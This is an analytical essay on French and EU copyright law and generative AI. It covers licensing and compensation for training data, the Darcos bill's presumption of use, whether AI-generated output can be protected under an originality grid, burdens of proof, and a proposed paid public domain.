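French law normally entitles authors and performers to a share of revenue. It allows a flat fee when nobody can work out the basis for a share or check the figures. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier think these conditions often apply to AI. Tools that trace output back to particular works need access to the training data, and they work less well on style. For example, an image in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli may not reproduce any tree or castle from its films. Even an author who overcame these obstacles might receive only a small percentage of a very small sum.

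The developer could pay a flat fee every year or each time it retrained the model. The parties could also combine this fee with a share of revenue. GEMA, the German music society, proposes charging for both training and the income that AI-generated music later earns. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier like the idea of two payments but expect the second to be hard to monitor. They leave the choice to each contract and do not want early deals to set the terms for later ones.

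The price should also depend on the stage of use. In pre-training, one text can usually replace another, so each is worth little. Fine-tuning and retrieval need smaller amounts of specialised material, which gives the owner of a good archive more power to set a price. This suits newspapers and scientific publishers better than novelists, whose books are each one of millions in a pre-training set.

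To reduce the work involved, they suggest technical data providers that would act as one-stop shops. These providers could sign licences on behalf of rights holders and deliver the works as organised, usable datasets. They would need a mandate from the rights holders, who could still deal with developers directly.

Past use is harder to settle, because developers cannot yet selectively remove what a model has learned. Rights holders could sue for damages that reflect the developer's profits and the investment it saved. They could sign contracts that also cover earlier use. Or developers could pay into a compensation fund, though this would again replace consent with money. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier think it disproportionate to make a company rebuild its model, but not to make it pay for past use.

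### From the report to the Darcos bill

In its resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament supported a rebuttable presumption with a different trigger. Under certain conditions, it would apply when a provider failed to be fully transparent, so the rights holder would not have to look for signs of use in the output. The resolution is not binding, but it put pressure on the European Commission and encouraged supporters of a French law.

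French senators from several parties, among them Laure Darcos, Agnès Evren and Pierre Ouzoulias, had already tabled a bill. In an opinion on 19 March, the Conseil d'État found that France could adopt the measure without breaching EU law or the constitution, because rules of evidence are a matter for member states and the court would presume use rather than infringement. The Senate limited the bill to civil cases, as the Conseil d'État had suggested, and extended it to lawsuits already under way. It passed the bill unanimously on 8 April.

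The bill sets a lower threshold for the presumption than the 2025 report. A single sign is enough if it makes use of the work plausible and relates to the system's development, deployment or output. Maurel, who steered the bill through the Assembly's culture committee, thinks that proof of training on a pirate library should count, and that content in an author's style could. The novelist with the pirated book would probably succeed under either text, but one whose only evidence is a pastiche has a better chance under the bill.

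In committee on 2 June, the MP Prisca Thevenot proposed requiring a set of "concordant and serious" signs instead. Maurel replied that creators would then have to prove what the bill was supposed to help them prove, and the committee rejected the amendment. His reply seems too strong, since Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier had asked for serious signs and still expected the presumption to be useful. Their wording is also closer to the vaccine ruling, on which the case for national competence partly relies. The Conseil d'État saw no difficulty with a single sign, since the developer can rebut the presumption, but the Court of Justice would have the last word on EU law.

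### The case against the bill

Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, makes the opponents' case in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), arguing that a developer cannot prove that a particular work is absent from billions of parameters. But the developer could search its training data instead, and Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier expect that a list of the content used would settle most disputes. Maurel adds that a company that chooses its data should be able to trace it.

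This is a good answer for future models, whose developers can keep a register from the start. It is less convincing for older models, because the bill would apply to pending cases and a company cannot recreate records it never kept. Even a full register leaves some doubt about what counts as use. If the dataset contains a review that quotes three pages of a novel, the developer has copied part of the book without ever having the whole. Claimants have the opposite worry, which Bodart raised, that a developer might give the court an incomplete version of the data it controls.

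Rudoni also asks why the law needs a presumption at all. The Conseil d'État mentioned that a court could appoint an expert, and a claimant can already request one. This is probably his best point, and it favours the disclosure order from the 2025 report. But an expert still needs the data, and the presumption gives the developer a reason to supply it.

He also predicts a wave of lawsuits and a French form of "copyright trolling", in which people sue mainly to extract settlements. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier had considered the risk of overloaded courts, but thought that cost would deter claimants acting alone, as does Maurel. If they are right, the presumption will mostly serve publishers, producers and collecting societies, at least until group actions work. Its supporters would answer that its main purpose is to get developers to negotiate. Several MPs said in June that the prospect of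 the bill had already restarted some talks, though they were arguing for its adoption and gave few details.

The political objection was about French industry. Roger Chudeau, of the far-right Rassemblement national, compared the bill to the Maginot line and warned that it would drive investors away. Most MPs of the centre-right Horizons group wanted a European rule instead. Supporters answered that rights holders were mainly targeting American and Chinese companies, not Mistral. But the bill applies to companies of any nationality, and one of its supporters told the committee that a French publisher was accusing Mistral of using more than 200 of its books. A stronger reply is that the presumption sets no price, so a rights holder can charge a small French developer less than a large American one.

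The committee approved the Senate's text unchanged in June. Maurel had insisted on this because he thought both chambers had to pass the same text for the bill to become law before Parliament suspended its work for the 2027 presidential election. The communist-led group planned to bring the bill to the full Assembly on its reserved day, when a group sets the agenda, but the Assembly did not get to it. The Socialists then put the bill on the agenda for their own reserved day, 19 November. By then, MPs had tabled 110 amendments to its only article.

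The committee voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November, according to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026). The next day, the Assembly ran out of time before it reached the bill, as Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reported. The compromise may win over some opponents, but if the Assembly adopts it, the bill has to go back to the Senate, causing the delay Maurel wanted to avoid. Until a law passes, the novelist can still ask a judge to infer use under Article 1382, but she will need serious, specific and consistent signs.

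## Who owns what AI produces

In their 2020 report, Bensamoun and Farchy concluded that copyright needs a human author and that ordinary copyright applies when a creator uses AI as a tool. For output with no obvious author, they listed several options without choosing one. Courts could make the test of originality more objective by looking for it in the work rather than the author. The law could treat the system's designer as an indirect author. Legislators could create a special right, within copyright or alongside it. Finally, the output could fall into the public domain.

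In *Rapport de mission relatif au statut des productions de l’intelligence artificielle*, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2026) choose a moderate version of the objective test for output that a human has directed, and the public domain for the rest. Under the moderate version, a judge looks for the author's creative choices in the finished object and does not try to reconstruct the author's state of mind. They reject a more radical version that would protect anything resembling a work, whether or not a human had created it.

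Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier don't discuss the AI's designer at length, but one of their arguments rules out treating the designer as the author. Some American scholars wanted to borrow the "work made for hire" doctrine, under which the law treats an employer as the author. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier answer that this rule only decides who holds the rights in a work that people have already created, so it cannot turn machine output into a work. The designer of an image generator has also made no choices about any particular image.

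The case for a special right is no stronger. EU law adapted copyright to software in 1991, but a program must still be its author's own intellectual creation. Since 1988 the United Kingdom has offered fifty years of copyright for computer-generated works with no human author. But those works must still be original, which seems to require a human, and in March 2026 the British government announced plans to abolish the rule. Ukraine has a separate 25-year right for such output, on condition that the holder respects the rights in any works used to generate it. Hardly anyone using a model trained on millions of works could show that they had met this condition. The strongest objection is probably economic. Generating an image costs very little, and nobody has shown that people need an exclusive right to encourage them to do it.

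### Why originality stays as it is

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier call output "hybrid" when a human played an active part in making it. If the human's choices reach the threshold of originality, the output is a hybrid creation, and copyright protects it like any other work. Copyright does not cover synthetic productions, which are generated without significant human intervention.

They see no need for a new definition of originality to draw this line, mainly because of *Mio/Konektra*, the EU Court of Justice's ruling of 4 December 2025 on furniture design. The Court held that a single standard applies to every kind of work, so a member state cannot set a higher threshold for applied art. It also held that a free choice is not necessarily a creative one, that judges may not presume creativity, and that an author's intentions count only if they show in the work. France's Cour de cassation applied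 the ruling in another furniture case on 9 April 2026, overturning a judgment because the appeal court had not explained how the design choices reflected the designer's personality.

Neither case involved AI, so extending them to AI is an inference. It is a reasonable one, since a single standard leaves little room for a different threshold for each tool. A report to the Assemblée nationale in July 2026 made the same distinction between hybrid and fully generated works but proposed writing it into the intellectual property code. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier think judges can already apply it.

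### The assessment grid

To help judges, they borrow a method from *Painer*, a 2011 ruling in which the EU court explained how a portrait photograph can be original although a machine records it. The photographer chooses the pose and lighting beforehand, the framing and angle during the shot, and the developing technique afterwards. The grid looks for similar choices around the moment of generation:

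| Moment | Signs of creative direction | Signs of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Before | An artistic plan; precise instructions that show in the result | A generic prompt; no specific settings |
| During | Successive instructions that gradually shape the result | Repeated general requests; picking from whatever comes back |
| After | Substantial retouching; integration into a larger composition | Keeping the raw result; purely technical corrections |

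Creative direction at any one of these moments is enough. A group of European rights holders proposed three conditions, roughly one for each moment, but Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier warn that requiring all three would set a higher threshold than the EU standard.

The judge then checks that the claimed choices are visible in the object, because describing the creative process is not enough if the result shows no trace of it. The judge also asks whether any user giving equally generic instructions would have obtained much the same kind of result, in which case the image bears nobody's personal imprint.

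The comparison with photography has limits because, as Wery (2026) notes in *Créer avec l'IA*, AI is far more autonomous and unpredictable than a camera. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier reply that copyright has long accepted chance in art. Jackson Pollock could not predict where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and layers and directed the movement. In their view, a user can likewise be an author by steering an unpredictable system towards a result, but not by simply accepting what it generates.

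They concede that the difference between direction and delegation is a matter of degree. But originality is a threshold, and a work just above it receives full copyright. A small difference in how a judge reads a few prompts can therefore decide whether an image is protected for decades or not at all. Ordinary copyright has the same threshold, but there may now be far more borderline cases.

### Two images of a lighthouse

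Suppose someone types "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting" and keeps the first image unchanged. The image is a synthetic production because the prompt is generic and the model supplied the composition, however striking it may be. Another user with an equally vague prompt would get different waves and clouds and have no better claim to them.

A longer prompt would not necessarily help a user claim copyright. In February 2026 a Munich district court refused copyright in AI-generated logos, one of which came from a 1,700-character prompt. The court compared this prompt to a written specification for a human developer, because it left the actual design decisions to the AI. The court added that copyright does not reward time, money or diligence. In an experiment that Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier cite, the Spanish law professor Pilar Cámara Águila gave Gemini the same detailed prompt several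 times within minutes. The four images differed radically in pose, setting, colour and style.

Now suppose an illustrator plans a poster in which the lighthouse leans like a tired man and the storm consists of flat bands of colour. Over forty rounds of prompting, she adjusts the tilt, simplifies the waves and rejects images that don't fit her plan. She then redraws the lamp, repaints the sea and adds a small figure on the rocks. The retouching alone could earn her copyright. Without it, she would have to rely on her prompting, which the Munich court accepts in principle can be enough if the user's creative elements dominate the output. If she had only asked forty times for something "more dramatic" and picked her favourite, she would probably fail.

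A judge sees only the finished poster, where the tilt of the tower looks the same whether it came from the illustrator's instructions or from the model. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier insist that the object comes first, but they accept that checking the trace means going back to the process. The object can show that someone or something made expressive choices, but only drafts, prompts or testimony can show who made them. The check on other users doesn't solve this, because it compares the illustrator with people who gave "equally generic" instructions, and a judge must first decide whether the illustrator's instructions were generic.

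### The American test of control

The US Copyright Office asks how far a human controlled the expression. In January 2025 it concluded that prompts alone, even when revised many times, do not give users enough control, because users convey ideas and the system determines how to express them. The office does protect human selection, arrangement and modification of AI output. That month it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose author had repeatedly regenerated chosen parts.

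In the United States, the illustrator could therefore claim copyright in her retouching and perhaps in the arrangement, but not in the parts the model generated. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier would give her copyright in the whole poster if it bore her imprint. They describe the American test as quantitative, based on how much control the person had, and the European test as qualitative, based on the person's imprint on the work.

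The gap may be narrower in practice than this suggests. Even in Europe, a copier infringes only by taking original expressive elements, so someone who copied a patch of sky that the model had supplied might not infringe the illustrator's copyright. The main disagreement is about images shaped by prompts alone. The Beijing Internet Court protected one in 2023, after the user had gone through many rounds of prompting and chosen detailed settings, but none of the German rulings that Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier discuss protected such an image. American courts have not settled the point. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2026, but the applicant in that case claimed no human contribution to the image.

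### Who has to prove what

French law presumes that the person named on a work is its author, but not that the work is original. Someone who claims that AI made an image disputes both authorship and originality, because they deny that the image has an author and that anyone's creative choices appear in it.

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier divide the burden of proof into two steps. The challenger must first produce concrete signs that the content came from a machine without decisive human intervention. The claimant has nothing to prove until the challenger does so, but must then show that the expressive choices visible in the object are their own.

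Two German rulings on works suspected of being AI-generated had opposite outcomes. In December 2025 the Frankfurt regional court ruled on song lyrics set to AI-generated music. The challenger's expert thought that AI had probably written the lyrics too, citing breaks in logic and a formulaic style. The court found this too abstract and noted that such breaks can be artistic licence. The claimant swore that she had written the words without AI, and won. In April 2026 the Düsseldorf appeal court ruled in a dispute over underwater pictures of dogs. It warned the party claiming copyright that the image looked computer-generated, but that party did not outline any creative choices and lost.

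Both were interim proceedings, in which German courts accept a sworn statement more readily than they might at a full trial. The Frankfurt ruling is still reassuring for authors, because software that detects "AI style" would not be enough to defeat their claims. It is less reassuring for defendants, because a claimant could lie in the sworn statement.

A presumption of originality would be simpler. A separate 2020 report to the council came close to proposing one. The challenger would have had to establish a serious doubt before the claimant had to identify what made the work original. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier borrow this sequence but reject a change in the law. Under *Mio/Konektra*, judges may not presume creativity, and a general presumption would also help people who claim machine output as their own work. Bensamoun supports a presumption of use in training cases, which is consistent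 with this position because whether a developer used a work is a question of fact, while originality is a concept of EU law.

They say that the first step of their two-step method presumes nothing, because a court does not require proof of an undisputed fact. But they acknowledge that in French practice a simple denial in written pleadings seems to be enough to put originality in dispute. French judges would therefore have to demand more from challengers than they apparently do now, even though the method is supposed to leave the law unchanged.

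Creators also have a strong reason to keep prompts, drafts and intermediate versions. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier worry that platforms or collecting societies might demand such records before they deal with an author, which would amount to a formality the Berne Convention forbids. Since 2023 the German society VG Wort has required authors to confirm that the works they register contain no AI-generated text. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier accept such a declaration as evidence, but argue that neither copyright nor payment must depend on it. The distinction is legally sound, but it may not help an illustrator much if they kept no files and have to answer a well-supported challenge. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier try to reduce this problem by accepting witnesses and sworn statements as well as records.

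### The public domain, free or paid

A synthetic production enters the public domain as soon as the system generates it. A novel normally does so only when its copyright expires, and in France the author's moral right survives even then. A synthetic production has no author and so carries no moral right. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier see this as the ordinary consequence of copyright's limits, since whatever the law does not reserve remains free to use. They also see a practical benefit, because a publisher or producer who wants to license a work and stop others from copying it still has a reason to employ humans.

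Neighbouring rights could undermine this. A performer's right requires a human performance, but producers of recordings and films have rights that reward investment, and the law's wording does not clearly exclude synthetic content. A company could then release thousands of AI-generated songs and collect a share of the money meant for human music. The risk is considerable, since the streaming service Deezer said in April 2026 that AI-generated tracks made up 44% of its new uploads. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier recommend excluding synthetic productions based on the purpose of these rights. A court that read the law literally could disagree, so legislation would be safer here than it is for originality.

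Free output also competes with paid work. Some venues already refuse to pay the fee for playing recorded music, saying they play only synthetic tracks. This competition is part of the background to the paid public domain, an idea Victor Hugo supported in 1878 for the works of dead authors. Applied to AI, it would let anyone use a synthetic production without permission, but whoever made it public would pay a flat fee into a fund for creators. Private use would be free. The fee would depend on public use, not profit, so it would apply to a flyer for an academic conference as well as a company's online advertisement.

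The fee is meant to make synthetic content less attractive and steer demand towards human work, including work made partly with AI. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier do not want it to compensate authors for AI training, since that might legitimise unlicensed use. For the same reason, they reject a German proposal for a collective payment right against AI providers. They also argue that a charge on providers would not discourage the people who choose AI over a human. This seems overstated, because providers could pass the charge on to those people through their prices. A few large companies would also be much easier to bill than every individual user, such as someone printing a flyer.

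The news site ElectronLibre wrote that the report opens a new debate in France on a paid public domain. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier describe how it might work but call it prospective, because nothing obliges people to reveal that they used AI, and the system would rely largely on their good faith. The AI Act does require disclosure of deepfakes, and providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic content, but users can remove these marks. Even an accurate label would not settle whether the fee was due, since hybrid creations would be exempt. A company could avoid paying by claiming that an employee had directed the image, and someone would have to use the grid to assess that claim, even for a flyer.

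### Protection against AI output

AI output can also infringe someone else's rights, whether or not it is itself protected. Following *Mio/Konektra*, the test is whether the output recognisably reproduces the original expressive elements of an earlier work, and a similar overall impression is not enough. The output must also derive from the earlier work, so coincidence is a defence. Derivation may be hard to prove when nobody outside the company knows what the model was trained on. An infringer who acted in good faith is still open to a civil claim for damages.

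Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier treat a technique or an artistic movement as an idea that anyone may use, for example by asking for an impressionist harbour. But they think copyright can protect a style when it amounts to an author's personal imprint, fixed in elements that others can identify. The clearest cases are recognisable characters and fictional worlds, and their examples include Mario, the Batmobile and the films of Studio Ghibli.

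Mario and the Batmobile are easy cases, because a court can compare a specific design with the output. Ghibli is harder, because an image can imitate the studio's style without copying anything specific from its films. Ordinary infringement law already covers an image that contains an identifiable character. But if an image has only soft light, rounded faces and lush countryside, protecting that combination could give one studio control over a way of drawing. The idea of a personal imprint is therefore most useful for images between these two, where several recurring elements together point to one author. Judges will have to decide how many elements are enough.

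A user might also rely on the exception for pastiche. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier read the EU court's *Pelham II* ruling as requiring a recognisable artistic dialogue with the earlier work, perceptible differences from it and a visible human contribution. Purely synthetic output will rarely qualify. An illustrator who directed and retouched a parody of a famous poster would have a better chance, because her creative work supports both her claim to copyright in the parody and her defence under the exception.

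Where copyright does not apply, French law offers an action for parasitism, or free-riding on another's economic value. The claimant has to identify a specific value and show that the defendant meant to profit from it. An artist with a well-known visual identity could sue a company that sold imitations, even if the two did not compete for customers. A little-known illustrator would find it much harder to show that her style had an economic value of its own, although a model can imitate it just as easily.
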